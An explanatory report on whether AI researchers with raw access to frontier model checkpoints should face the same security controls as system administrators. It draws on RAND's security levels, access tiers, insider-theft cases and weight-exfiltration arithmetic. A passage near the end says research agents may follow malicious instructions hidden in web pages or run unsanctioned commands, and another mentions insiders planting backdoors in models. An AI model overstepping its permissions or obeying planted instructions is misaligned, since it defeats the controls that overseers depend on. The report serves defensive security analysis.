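# Whether AI researchers with access to frontier model checkpoints should face the same controls as system administrators

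## Checkpoints, administrators and the question in dispute

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, store each model as a set of very large files. Researchers and machine-learning engineers routinely open, copy and alter these files. The system administrators who run the computers can usually access them too. Organisations have long placed special controls on administrators, because a dishonest administrator, or an outsider who obtains an administrator's login, can do unusual damage. Whether researchers with access to the same files should face the same controls is much less settled.

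### What the files hold

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, which starts with random values and adjusts them over weeks or months until the model predicts well. A checkpoint is one or more files storing the weights from some point during or after training. A person with raw checkpoint access can read those files, while a chatbot customer can only send the model inputs and receive outputs.

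A checkpoint from the middle of training contains the model's weights and data from the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts them. The optimizer keeps running statistics on every weight, and training cannot restart properly without these. Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2026), in *DataStates-LLM*, measured both parts for Llama 2, an older family of models from Meta. In the version with roughly 7 billion weights, the weights took up 13 gigabytes and the optimizer's data took up 82 gigabytes, spread over more than 150 files. Someone would need all of this to continue the training run exactly where it stopped, but only the 13 gigabytes of weights to run the model.

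Frontier checkpoints are far bigger. Companies that keep their weights secret seldom publish file sizes, so the best guide is the open-weight models, which anyone may download. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the size of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as 1.56 terabytes. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, put its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same number of parameters, at about 5.6 terabytes with 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter and about 1.4 terabytes with four bits (half a byte). Kimi K3 itself uses four-bit weights, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* page, which accounts for its relatively small size. Frontier checkpoints therefore do run to terabytes, but they are still portable. A 1.4-terabyte file fits on a portable drive, and an ordinary one-gigabit office connection could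 transfer it out in a little over three hours if nothing stopped it.

### Why a copy matters

In its 2024 report on protecting model weights, the American research organisation RAND explained the weights' value by comparing attackers who have them with attackers who don't. An attacker without the weights must reproduce the training data, algorithmic improvements and computing power that went into them. The computing power reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. An attacker who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the design that fixes how the numbers fit together, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

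The second attacker also escapes supervision. A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse and close an account, but it can do neither for a copy running on someone else's machines. The attacker can also retrain the copy.

The company also cannot get a stolen model back. Copying leaves the original in place, and every further copy is as good as the first. A company can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but it has no such remedy for a stolen model, which loses value only as better models arrive. By RAND's count, one, and arguably two, of the best models then in existence had already been stolen by 2024. RAND cited press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

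### What researchers do with checkpoints

The most routine use of checkpoints is recovery from failure. A large training run occupies thousands of processors for weeks, and some of them break. Maurya and colleagues cite the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which used about 16,000 processors for 54 days and suffered a failure every 2.8 hours, or some 460 in total. The training software therefore saves a checkpoint at intervals and resumes from a recent one after a failure. Conventional systems save the entire model and optimizer state each time, but *LayerCheck* (2026) proposes saving fast-changing layers more often than slow ones. Engineers also load an earlier checkpoint when the model's error suddenly jumps, then change a setting and try again.

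Fine-tuning starts from a checkpoint too. The researcher loads it, trains the model further on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of data, and saves the result, often as another full set of weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that capability improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. If so, researchers have more reason than before to keep returning to the same valuable files.

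To evaluate a model, researchers run a fixed set of tests on it, sometimes on a whole series of checkpoints to see when an ability or a fault appeared. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) describes a small-scale example in which a 12-layer model was saved at short intervals and then at longer ones, and its error on unseen text was measured at every save. Many tests of this kind require only the model's outputs. Interpretability researchers also need access to the model's internal workings, which they use to try to explain its behaviour. They feed text to the model and record the values that pass between its layers, or alter some of the numbers and watch what changes, neither of which is possible through an ordinary chat interface.

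Reinforcement learning also constantly moves copies of the weights from one group of machines to another. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks, receives scores, and is adjusted towards whatever scored well. One set of processors produces the attempts while another updates the weights, so new weights must repeatedly travel from the second set to the first. The two sets are often in separate clusters. According to *ROSE* (2026), a single transfer between clusters can take up to 145 seconds even over very fast links. *TensorHub* (2026) tested transfers between data centres with a model of 9 billion parameters. When every machine fetched its own copy over the long link, each processor waited 7.8 seconds. When one copy crossed the link and then spread locally, the first two processors waited 2.5 seconds and the others 0.45 seconds.

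Engineers have built a good deal of software to speed up this copying. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) describes a production system that saves checkpoints and re-divides them for a different arrangement of processors as it loads them. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) reduces traffic by transferring only part of the weights. It used ByteCheckpoint as a baseline because ByteCheckpoint sends the complete model state at every refresh.

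A large movement of weights is not in itself suspicious, so a security team has to know where the files are going and who started the job. Programs do nearly all of this reading and copying, and RAND observed that most uses of weights "do not require flexible read access to the full weights" by a person. But having a program handle the weights gives little protection if it runs with a researcher's own permissions and the researcher can edit it.

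### Why administrators work under special rules

An administrator is a person whose account can change systems, permissions or logs that other people depend on. Microsoft's *Secure and govern privileged access* gives the usual reasoning for controlling such accounts. A small number of them manage access to most or all of an organisation's assets, and an attacker who captures one can bypass security controls and move from system to system. The British government guidance *10 steps managing user privileges* warns that an intruder with this kind of access can also alter security settings and delete audit logs. The organisation may then never learn what happened.

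Official definitions follow the same reasoning. The *Security Standard* of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, revised in May 2026, defines a privileged user as someone whose job role authorises them "to perform security-relevant functions that standard users are not". Its examples are managing security configurations, altering system operations and administering other people's accounts. The *privileged user* entry from NIST, the American standards agency, has nearly the same wording but adds that such a person is "therefore, trusted".

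These definitions fit researchers badly because they depend on what a user can do to a system, and their examples do not include reading a valuable file. DWP does extend its standard to AI, but the standard covers only access to *modify* training data or model weights. On a literal reading, a researcher who fine-tunes a model would qualify and one who only studies its internals would not, though either could take the same file. DWP is a benefits ministry and did not write its standard for frontier laboratories, but the gap shows that existing definitions do not settle whether researchers should face the same controls as administrators.

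Organisations apply three principles to such users. The first is least privilege, under which each account receives only the permissions its tasks require. In its digital handbook, for example, the UK Cabinet Office tells its developers to use cloud accounts in a read-only role by default and to take on an administrator's role only when a specific task demands it, in sessions of less than 12 hours.

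Just-in-time access applies the same principle to time. The organisation grants permission for a stated task and a limited period, and the system withdraws it automatically. DWP requires this instead of permanent administrative access wherever technically feasible. Microsoft's *Establish a privileged access strategy* pairs it with "just-enough" access.

The remaining idea is to rank accounts by what they control. DWP uses four tiers:

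| Tier | What the account controls | DWP's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The root of trust on which all other administration relies | The root cloud account that manages every other account's privileges |
| 1 | Critical systems, without the power to create tier-zero access | Administrators of a critical database of sensitive information |
| 2 | A small number of components | Full control of one front-end web server |
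| 3 | A narrow set of permitted actions | A helpdesk worker who resets passwords |

The scheme derives from Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges*, which barred tier-zero accounts from less secure machines and administrative work from computers used for email and browsing. DWP's *Privileged Users Security policy* bases the tier on the impact of the asset "rather than the job title".

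A checkpoint has no obvious place in this ranking. Microsoft has since replaced the tiers with a broader scheme, described in *Design an enterprise access architecture*, in which tier zero becomes the "control plane". Models and other intellectual property belong to a separate "data/workload plane", which Microsoft describes as the primary objective of most attacks. Tier-zero accounts are therefore dangerous largely because they give access to assets like the weights. A researcher with raw checkpoint access can already reach the weights, but may have no authority over anything else on the network.

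Administrator-grade controls are the four measures organisations usually apply to system administrators. Administrators do sensitive work on a dedicated workstation with restricted browsing and software. Their permissions are temporary. The organisation monitors what they do, and a second person must approve the most sensitive actions.

### Which attackers the controls are for

How much protection a company needs depends on whom it hopes to stop. RAND's scale of five security levels is the usual reference:

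- **SL1** stops amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted attacks.
- **SL2** stops most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers who make a moderate effort.
- **SL3** stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- **SL4** stops most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored hacking groups and intelligence agencies.
- **SL5** could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

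RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. The step from SL2 to SL3 is the important one for researchers' access. RAND left insiders out of the SL2 threat model, even though it called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company that aims no higher than SL2 is therefore not trying to stop its own staff from taking the weights, though it must still defend against outsiders who break into a researcher's account.

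### Job or power

The dispute is over whether administrator-grade controls should apply only to administrators, with researchers under the rules for other staff, or to anyone who can take a frontier model's weights, whatever their job title. It concerns only researchers with raw checkpoint access. Those who work on small experimental models, or who query a frontier model as a customer would, cannot take its weights.

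One answer is that a researcher who can leak the model as easily as an administrator should face the same controls. Advocates of lighter controls reply that a researcher usually cannot change other people's permissions or erase the logs, and needs a freer working environment to do research at all. The third answer is to design the systems so that people can work with the weights but cannot take them. RAND's "permitted interfaces", software that lets authorised users work with weights while making them hard to copy, are an example of this approach.

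The experts RAND interviewed disagreed on a closely related question, how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts that number aggressively, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND thought better interfaces could ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. A company could also take raw access away from most researchers and apply the full package of controls to the few who keep it.

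## Does checkpoint access give a researcher the power of an administrator?

Access to a frontier model ranges from typing questions into an internal chatbot, as a contractor might, to deciding which accounts may open the weight files. The closer a researcher's access is to the second, the more their power resembles an administrator's.

### A ladder of access

Charnock and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sorted the access that companies give outside testers into three levels. Black-box access covers only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access covers the weights and the values the model computes with them. That works for testers, but it does not separate reading the weights from copying them, and it leaves out the people who run the systems. For a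 company's own staff, six rungs are more useful:

| Access | What the person can take | What they can alter | What they can conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending text queries | The model's answers, which can help train an imitation | Nothing | Little, if the company records each query |
| Seeing log-probabilities and fine-tuning through an interface | Better material for an imitation, and clues to the model's size and design | A separate version of the model, which the company keeps | Harmful training examples among harmless ones |
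| Running their own code beside the weights | Whatever the code can send out, up to the whole model | Experimental results, and any new version the code saves | Stolen data inside ordinary-looking results |
| Reading the weight files | The whole model, if data can leave | Nothing in the original | Their reason for reading, but not the record of it |
| Making copies | The whole model, and later use of any copy that escapes notice | The copies | A copy's existence, if nobody keeps track of copies |
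| Administering the systems | Every model on those systems | Permissions, security settings, logs and the files themselves | Their own actions and other people's |

Even someone who can only send text to a model can take something of value by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model to imitate it, which is known as distillation. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) therefore rated the risk of model theft through queries as medium rather than low. But distillation doesn't yield the original model's weights. RAND estimated that extracting those through queries would probably take months if the company capped each user at 100 tokens, or word fragments, per second.

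Log-probabilities are the model's estimates of how likely each possible next token is. They carry more information than the chosen token alone, and Charnock's group warned that an attacker can use them to infer internal details such as the model's size and architecture. Someone who fine-tunes through an interface supplies the training examples, while the company's software does the training and keeps the resulting weights. The version they get to use may have lost its safety training.

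The risk becomes much harder to judge once people can run their own code beside the weights, because it depends on what that code can send back. RAND gave two examples of functions that look harmless but can leak information about the weights. The first returns a single weight, chosen by its position, so someone who runs it enough times can copy the entire model. The second runs the model with any loss function the user chooses and returns the result. A loss function is the formula that scores a model's errors, but an engineer could choose one that returns information about the weights instead.

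In this kind of theft, someone combines several individually authorised operations to get data out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force that works with frontier laboratories, calls this a composition attack and finds that current security features in AI chips have no mechanism to prevent it. A reviewer who approves jobs one at a time could easily miss it too.

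Reading the files and copying them are separate levels of access because a company can authorise one without the other. For instance, someone has to copy the full weights to a new data centre, but most researchers never need to. RAND's benchmark for SL3, the security level meant to stop disgruntled employees, allows up to 100 people to run their own code under an output limit, up to 50 to work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies. An administrator may hold none of these permissions on an ordinary day, but can usually grant them.

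### Where the two kinds of power differ

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, compared several kinds of access by the harms each could enable. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Four of their eight risk categories show the difference between a researcher's position and an administrator's best:

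| Access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Not rated | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not rated | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | High |

A high rating means the access is a primary way to carry out the attack, and a medium rating means it helps but isn't the primary way. By these ratings, someone who can read the weights is the more direct theft risk, while someone with infrastructure access is more dangerous in attacks that let an intruder keep their access. Hurel and colleagues described infrastructure access as the "hardest to detect and revoke".

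The ratings are indicative, and they concern outside evaluators, whose infrastructure access may be limited to seeing how the servers are set up. An employee who administers the weight storage has much more power, because they can give themselves permission to read the files and so add the researcher's power to their own.

Administrators also have powers that reading a checkpoint does not confer. They can give other people access, including outsiders, and they can turn off an alarm before a theft or delete the evidence afterward. They can stop a service the whole company relies on. Their access usually extends to every model on the system, including those the company has yet to train.

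A company can take some of this power away from administrators. From SL2 upwards, RAND recommends recording every sensitive interaction in a log that accepts new entries but no edits. If the people who administer the weight storage do not also administer that log, they cannot erase the record of what they did. The difference in power between administrators and researchers therefore depends partly on how a company designs its systems, and it is largest where a few people administer everything.

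Researchers have some advantages that administrators lack. A storage administrator may see hundreds of checkpoints with uninformative names, while a researcher knows which one performed best, what architecture it needs and how to run it. A researcher's large transfers also look routine, because they are usually for legitimate work. Researchers who train models also know how to tamper with them. They could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger, and administrators' logs would show only another training run. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, list this sort of sabotage among the three main harms a rogue insider could cause, alongside theft and catastrophic misuse. They warn that it could compound over time and be difficult to detect.

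A researcher who can read a checkpoint and send data out has the same power as an administrator to steal that model. But the administrator can steal more models, hide the theft better and give others access, while the researcher is probably better placed to corrupt the model without anyone noticing.

### The argument for equal treatment

The case for putting such researchers under administrator-grade controls has four premises:

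1. Whoever can read the weight files can copy them.
2. Nobody can recall a leaked copy.
3. Controls should match the harm a person can do, whatever their job title.
4. Administrator-grade controls reduce that harm at an acceptable cost.

If all four premises are true, researchers with raw checkpoint access should work under these controls, even if administrators are more dangerous in some respects. Suppose a company thinks it worth restricting anyone who could cause a certain amount of damage. If leaking its best model would cause more than that, the company should restrict researchers who could leak it, even though an administrator could do worse. To defeat the argument, a critic has to show that administrators' extra powers are the reason for the controls, or that one of the premises is false.

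### Can everyone who reads the files copy them?

On an ordinary computer system, checkpoint access does give a researcher the power of an administrator. A program reads a file by loading its contents into memory, and can then write those contents somewhere else. File systems have no practical way to allow reading while preventing copying. RAND's SL3 benchmark denies direct read access even to authorised users because such access "enables trivial copying".

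Copying a checkpoint is also quick. A 1-terabyte checkpoint takes about 13 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits a second, or about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second, if the connection runs at its full rated speed and nothing limits outgoing traffic.

A thief could do better by taking less. RAND advised companies to assume that an attacker will keep only 4 bits of each weight, since models in that form still perform decently. It added that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities in a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its weights into groups and uses only some of them for any given token. If the original checkpoint stores 16 bits per weight, the times shrink accordingly:

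| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights, at 16 bits each | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| All the weights, at 4 bits each | 250 gigabytes | 3 minutes | 33 minutes |
| A quarter of the weights, at 4 bits each | 62.5 gigabytes | 50 seconds | 8 minutes |

A careless thief who also took the optimizer's data, in the proportion measured for Llama 2, would need longer, about 16 hours over the 1-gigabit connection.

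The objection to this premise is that someone who can copy a file can't necessarily get it out of the building. RAND described an arrangement in which engineers may read the weights freely, run any code and look at unlimited output, but only on a computer or network with no outside connection. The ports are disabled, and guards make sure that no storage device enters or leaves the room. An engineer there can copy the weights but can take out only what they can remember or write down, which is effectively nothing for a file of this size. Output limits are meant to achieve the same result by letting data out too slowly to be useful to a thief.

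The objection holds where such an environment exists, but most research does not happen in one. RAND observed in 2024 that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, give the user full access to the weights. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, finds that existing standards do not sufficiently cover access controls for checkpointing systems.

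Anyone who can read a model's checkpoint files and freely send data out of the environment can take the model. Blocking data from leaving the environment removes most of a researcher's ability to steal the model, but much less of an administrator's, because an administrator has to manage the block and can lift it.

### Can anyone recall a leaked copy?

This is the least disputed of the four premises. Delaney and colleagues separate exfiltration, the removal of weights from the company, from other insider harms for this reason. In cases of sabotage or misuse, the company still hosts the model, so once it discovers the problem it can shut the model down, retrain it or close the account, but none of these remedies works on an exfiltrated copy.

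By comparison, much of the damage an administrator can do is repairable. Engineers can restore deleted files from a backup, restart a service and reset permissions. A week of disruption at a frontier company would be expensive but temporary. Judged by how hard the damage is to reverse, a researcher's worst act may be more serious than most of what an administrator could do without touching the weights.

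A partial leak may be harmless, however. RAND thought it unclear whether an attacker could make meaningful use of 1 percent of a model's weights, though it cautioned that this could change. A company that cannot undo a theft can also sometimes interrupt one, if it learns of the theft in time. An alert that a security officer reads within the hour could stop a 2.2-hour transfer halfway through, but it would come far too late for one that took 13 minutes. A log that somebody reviews the next morning would be too late for either, so it is much more useful against tampering than against theft.

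### Should controls follow the harm or the job?

DWP already bases its tiers for privileged users on the principle that controls should match potential harm. RAND goes further at SL2, where a single class of "sensitive interactions" covers direct access to the weights, code that can access the weights, and any code or configuration that affects the system's security. A researcher opening a checkpoint and an administrator changing a firewall setting would both have to connect from the internal network, use a hardware security key and leave a permanent record. These requirements are much less strict than requiring a dedicated workstation, so the benchmark supports putting both people in one class but doesn't settle how strict the controls for that class should be.

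Thiergart and colleagues do something similar for the most dangerous models. Their draft assigns every position in a company one of five sensitivity levels, based on the position's access to the protected models and to security-critical infrastructure. Governments have long based security clearances on what a person may see, so an analyst who reads secret documents needs one even if they administer no systems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) mentions extending the American clearance process to AI researchers in sensitive roles.

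Critics reply that if controls should match the harm a person could do, administrators should face stricter controls than researchers. An administrator can do everything a researcher can, and can also erase the logs, grant access to an accomplice or bring down the service.

An administrator's extra powers may not matter much for confidentiality alone, though. A thief only needs to stay hidden for the 13 minutes the transfer takes. After that, the log can't prevent the leak, so it makes little difference whether the thief can erase it. Someone whose only worry is losing the weights has little reason to treat researchers and administrators differently.

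That reply is partly right, but it leaves out what happens before the theft. An administrator who can raise an output limit or silence an alarm can defeat measures that would have stopped a researcher. Logs also give a researcher a strong reason not to attempt a theft, because they would show who did it, whereas an administrator who can edit them has less to fear. Logs don't deter an outsider using a stolen login, who expects the employee to be blamed. An administrator who isn't caught can also steal the next model. The administrator's extra powers therefore make no difference at a company with no working barriers, where either person can take the weights, but they matter more as the barriers improve.

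The number of people with access also affects the risk. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that many people have access to a large model's weights because collecting data and training the model takes an immense effort from many teams. As an invented example, suppose a company has 10 administrators and 200 researchers, and each account independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being compromised, either because its owner turns disloyal or because an outsider hijacks it. The chance of at least one compromise in a year is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 percent, among the administrators and 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent, among the researchers.

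This result means that researchers as a group may be the larger risk even if each one is less dangerous than an administrator, which is a reason to control them. But any inconvenience would fall on 200 people instead of 10, which is a reason not to. The result most clearly supports reducing the number of researchers with raw access. If only 20 kept it, the same calculation would give about 2 percent, and the company would have 180 fewer people to control. Google DeepMind's paper accordingly treats least privilege as the first line of defence, with a dedicated team continuously looking for access it can remove.

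Controls have to match the kind of harm as well as its size. Requiring two people to approve every change to permissions is pointless for a researcher who cannot change permissions, while a limit on outgoing data addresses something the researcher could do. The equal-harm principle therefore justifies treating a researcher with raw access as strictly as an administrator, but not necessarily with the same controls.

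Taken literally, the principle of matching controls to harm also applies to people who never open a weight file. Some of a company's most valuable secrets are algorithmic insights, the techniques that make its training work better than its rivals'. RAND found in a later report that these are harder to protect than weights because they are spread so widely. A senior researcher remembers many of them, which no workstation or output limit can prevent. Advocates of the principle have to accept that administrator controls are the wrong tool for some harms.

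### Do the controls reduce the harm at an acceptable cost?

This premise is an empirical claim, and showing that researchers have as much power as administrators would not establish it. It needs evidence of how much each control would do to stop a disloyal researcher or an outsider with a researcher's login, and of how much research the company would lose. The experts RAND interviewed agreed least about measures they expected to hamper productivity, collaboration and culture, and their estimates of both the benefits and the drawbacks varied widely. Someone could accept the argument up to this point and still reject the conclusion because the full set of controls is too burdensome, or because a less burdensome measure achieves as much.

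### Hard cases

A rule based on what people can actually do gives clear answers for most staff. Four kinds of employee are more difficult.

A rule like DWP's, which covers only access to modify a model, would not apply to an interpretability researcher. Yet the field's standard tools load the full weights, so anyone using them in an open environment could steal the model. Thiergart and colleagues propose running all interpretability work on protected models inside isolated "weight enclaves" that execute only tested and signed code and allow no interactive programming. Researchers would submit code and receive results without ever holding the files, which would give them far less power to steal the model than today's typical interpretability researcher has, and less need for a special workstation. They may also find it harder to follow up a surprising result immediately, since each new piece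 of code would have to pass testing first.

Launching a training job can give an engineer access to the weights even if they never open a weight file, because the job opens it for them. If the engineer can edit the job's code, or just the setting for where it saves checkpoints, a one-line change could send the weights somewhere else. This is presumably why RAND puts code that can access the weights in the same class as the weights themselves, and why its SL3 benchmark requires at least two people to approve updates to such code. An engineer who can rewrite the job and run it without review effectively has raw access to the weights. If they can only pick from a fixed menu of jobs with fixed destinations, they have little more power than someone who sends text queries.

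How strictly to control a researcher's access to an old or small model depends on what the model can do. Thiergart and colleagues apply their strictest rules only to "covered models", which cross capability thresholds the company sets. RAND likewise leaves out models whose weights are not critical and sees no point in guarding particular copies of a model that anyone can already download.

A model's age is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Delaney and colleagues ask companies to report how many people can access the weights of retired but highly capable models, which a thief could still run and retrain. Small models may be even harder to protect. A 10-gigabyte model could be copied over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in eight seconds, and RAND concedes that output limits might stop being workable if models that small had dangerous capabilities. A sensible company would exempt researchers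 working on harmless models from the special controls, provided their accounts cannot also access the dangerous ones.

A manager who approves requests for access counts as an administrator if their approval takes effect automatically, because they can then change permissions that the security of the weights depends on. This is true whatever their title, even if they have no technical skill and no permission to read any files. An outsider who hijacked the manager's account could approve a request from a second hijacked account, and the log would record the activity as ordinary work by a properly authorised researcher.

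Requiring another approver removes most of that power. RAND wants several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve each full copy of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues require two people for operations on protected weights, at least one of them from the most heavily vetted group of staff. A manager who can approve a request alone needs an administrator's restrictions, at least on the computer they use to approve it, but a manager who can only start a request under rules like these does not.

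## Disloyal employees and hijacked accounts

A disloyal researcher may use their own access to steal model weights, whether for money, out of belief or under pressure. An outsider may also take over a loyal researcher's computer or login and act in their name. In both cases, the system that stores the weights receives a valid request from an authorised user's account.

A control that stops disloyal employees may not stop outsiders who hijack accounts, and vice versa. A background check won't reveal that someone has stolen a loyal employee's password. A computer without email or web browsing gives an outsider fewer ways in, but it doesn't stop an authorised employee from wanting to steal the files.

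A disloyal employee knows which checkpoint is worth taking, can enter the building and can ask colleagues for favours. An outsider who hijacks an account has to learn their way around from inside it and can usually work only over the network, but may live in a country that won't extradite them. If the security team asks about a strange transfer, a loyal researcher whose account was hijacked will say they didn't make it, so the team will know there is an intruder, whereas a disloyal researcher may have an innocent explanation ready.

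### How an attacker gains an insider

Some insiders steal on their own initiative, and others work for an outside attacker. RAND listed several ways an attacker could get an insider, including recruiting an employee, extorting one, and getting the attacker's own candidate hired.

A recruiter working under false pretences hides who wants the information. They might pose as a consultancy that pays for expertise, or as a prospective employer, and start with harmless questions before asking for documents. The employee may realise they are breaking a rule without knowing who benefits. Job interviews make good cover because interviewers normally ask candidates about their past work. *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a US judge made much the same observation about genuine interviews.

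Extortion can force an employee to act against a company they have no wish to harm. The attacker might threaten to reveal a secret or to hurt relatives within reach. Hiring checks may miss this, since the pressure can begin years later.

In candidate placement, the person is already working for the attacker when they join. Colleagues may never see a change in the person's behaviour, because they did not know them before. An attacker probably has more openings in research than in system administration, because frontier companies employ more researchers, but a convincing research candidate needs years of training.

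RAND included a method only if it found evidence of successful real-world use, most of the experts who commented judged the method new but likely, or several experts testified to uses that were not public. However, only two of its 32 interviewees were insider-threat specialists. The list is better evidence that attackers have these methods than of how often they use them against AI companies.

### How an outsider takes over a loyal employee's account

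An outsider can steal an employee's password with a fake login page or a program that records keystrokes. They can also steal the data that keeps a browser logged in, which may let them skip a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone.

The best-known example, from outside AI, is the 2022 breach of LastPass, a password storage company. According to LastPass, the attacker exploited a flaw in media software on an engineer's home computer and installed a keystroke recorder. It captured the engineer's master password as they typed it, after they had passed the second login check. The attacker used the password to open the engineer's work vault, which held keys to the company's cloud storage, and then copied backups of customer data, including encrypted password vaults.

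Only four engineers had access to those keys. The victim kept the company's systems running, a job closer to an administrator's than a researcher's, and the theft involved no model weights. LastPass struggled at first to distinguish the intruder's activity from the engineer's because the login was genuine. It learned of the intrusion through alerts from its cloud provider's monitoring service. Britain's data-protection regulator fined LastPass's British company £1.2 million in December 2025.

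The same method would work against a researcher with raw checkpoint access who can reach the weights from an ordinary computer. The LastPass case also shows the limits of giving fewer people access. An attacker has fewer targets with four key holders than with 200, but still needs to compromise only one.

AI agents complicate the distinction between a disloyal insider and a hijacked account. Researchers now let agents write code, start training jobs and move files, often under the researcher's permissions. Logs may record the agent's actions as the researcher's, but a company can't predict what the agent will do from the researcher's background check or record of loyalty. An agent might misunderstand its task, follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page, or pursue its goal by means the researcher never approved. In July 2026, by OpenAI's account, several of its agents ran unsanctioned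 commands on the company's research computers. A company therefore has to set an agent's permissions separately from its user's.

### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft by an AI company's employee involved chip designs and data-centre software. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software that helped its graphics processors run AI jobs efficiently. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google had authorised him to see confidential information about its supercomputing data centres, including their hardware, their software and the AI models they supported.

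A senior official quoted in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said that Ding "abused his privileged access". Ding was not a researcher who trained models, and prosecutors did not describe him as an administrator with authority over other people's accounts. The official evidently used "privileged access" to mean access to valuable secrets, a much broader sense than the one in standards for administrators.

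Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. They covered the design of Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case did not include model weights. Ding copied material from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors said this helped him evade immediate detection.

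Google was already logging file transfers to services like the one Ding used. It also combined login records with door-badge records to spot employees who seemed to be in two places at once. The company first noticed a problem in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he didn't mention the earlier uploads.

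Later that month, Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It suspended his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. Investigators also found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at his American office on three days when he was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this.

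Google therefore had the evidence long before it understood its significance. Ding's case also shows that an insider responds to questioning differently from the owner of a hijacked account. The owner would have wanted to help Google look for other transfers, but Ding had good reason to keep it from looking beyond the one it had found.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence but upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria wrote that no evidence at trial linked the people Ding worked with in China to its government, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer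 Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years. By October, Ding was appealing his conviction and the State Department had sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

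The surviving convictions show that Ding took his employer's secrets while pursuing his own business interests. People sometimes cite his case as proof that foreign states recruit staff at AI companies, but the convictions don't support that. His uploads began about three weeks before the first emails in the indictment about a job at a Chinese company, so it isn't clear that anyone recruited him to steal.

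### The xAI engineer

Xuechen Li's job was much closer to that of the researchers whose access is in dispute. He had a doctorate in computer science and was among the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where he helped develop and train the Grok model. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he had access to components across all of the company's technology. The account of the theft below is xAI's allegation, and Li has denied wrongdoing.

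xAI alleged that on 25 July 2025, Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. The complaint also accuses him of renaming and compressing the files before he uploaded them, and of deleting his browser history and system logs.

xAI said it found the transfer on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from security software meant to detect and prevent such copying. That was 17 days after the upload and ten days after Li's last day at work. If the account is accurate, Li could erase traces on his own laptop but not the security software's record. An administrator in charge of that software might have been able to erase both. The review was still far too late to stop the files leaving.

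Public accounts of the case concern source code. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that Li was accused of taking the company's "entire code base". xAI counts model weights among its trade secrets, and its complaint doesn't fully list what it thinks Li took. Nobody has publicly established that weights were among the files.

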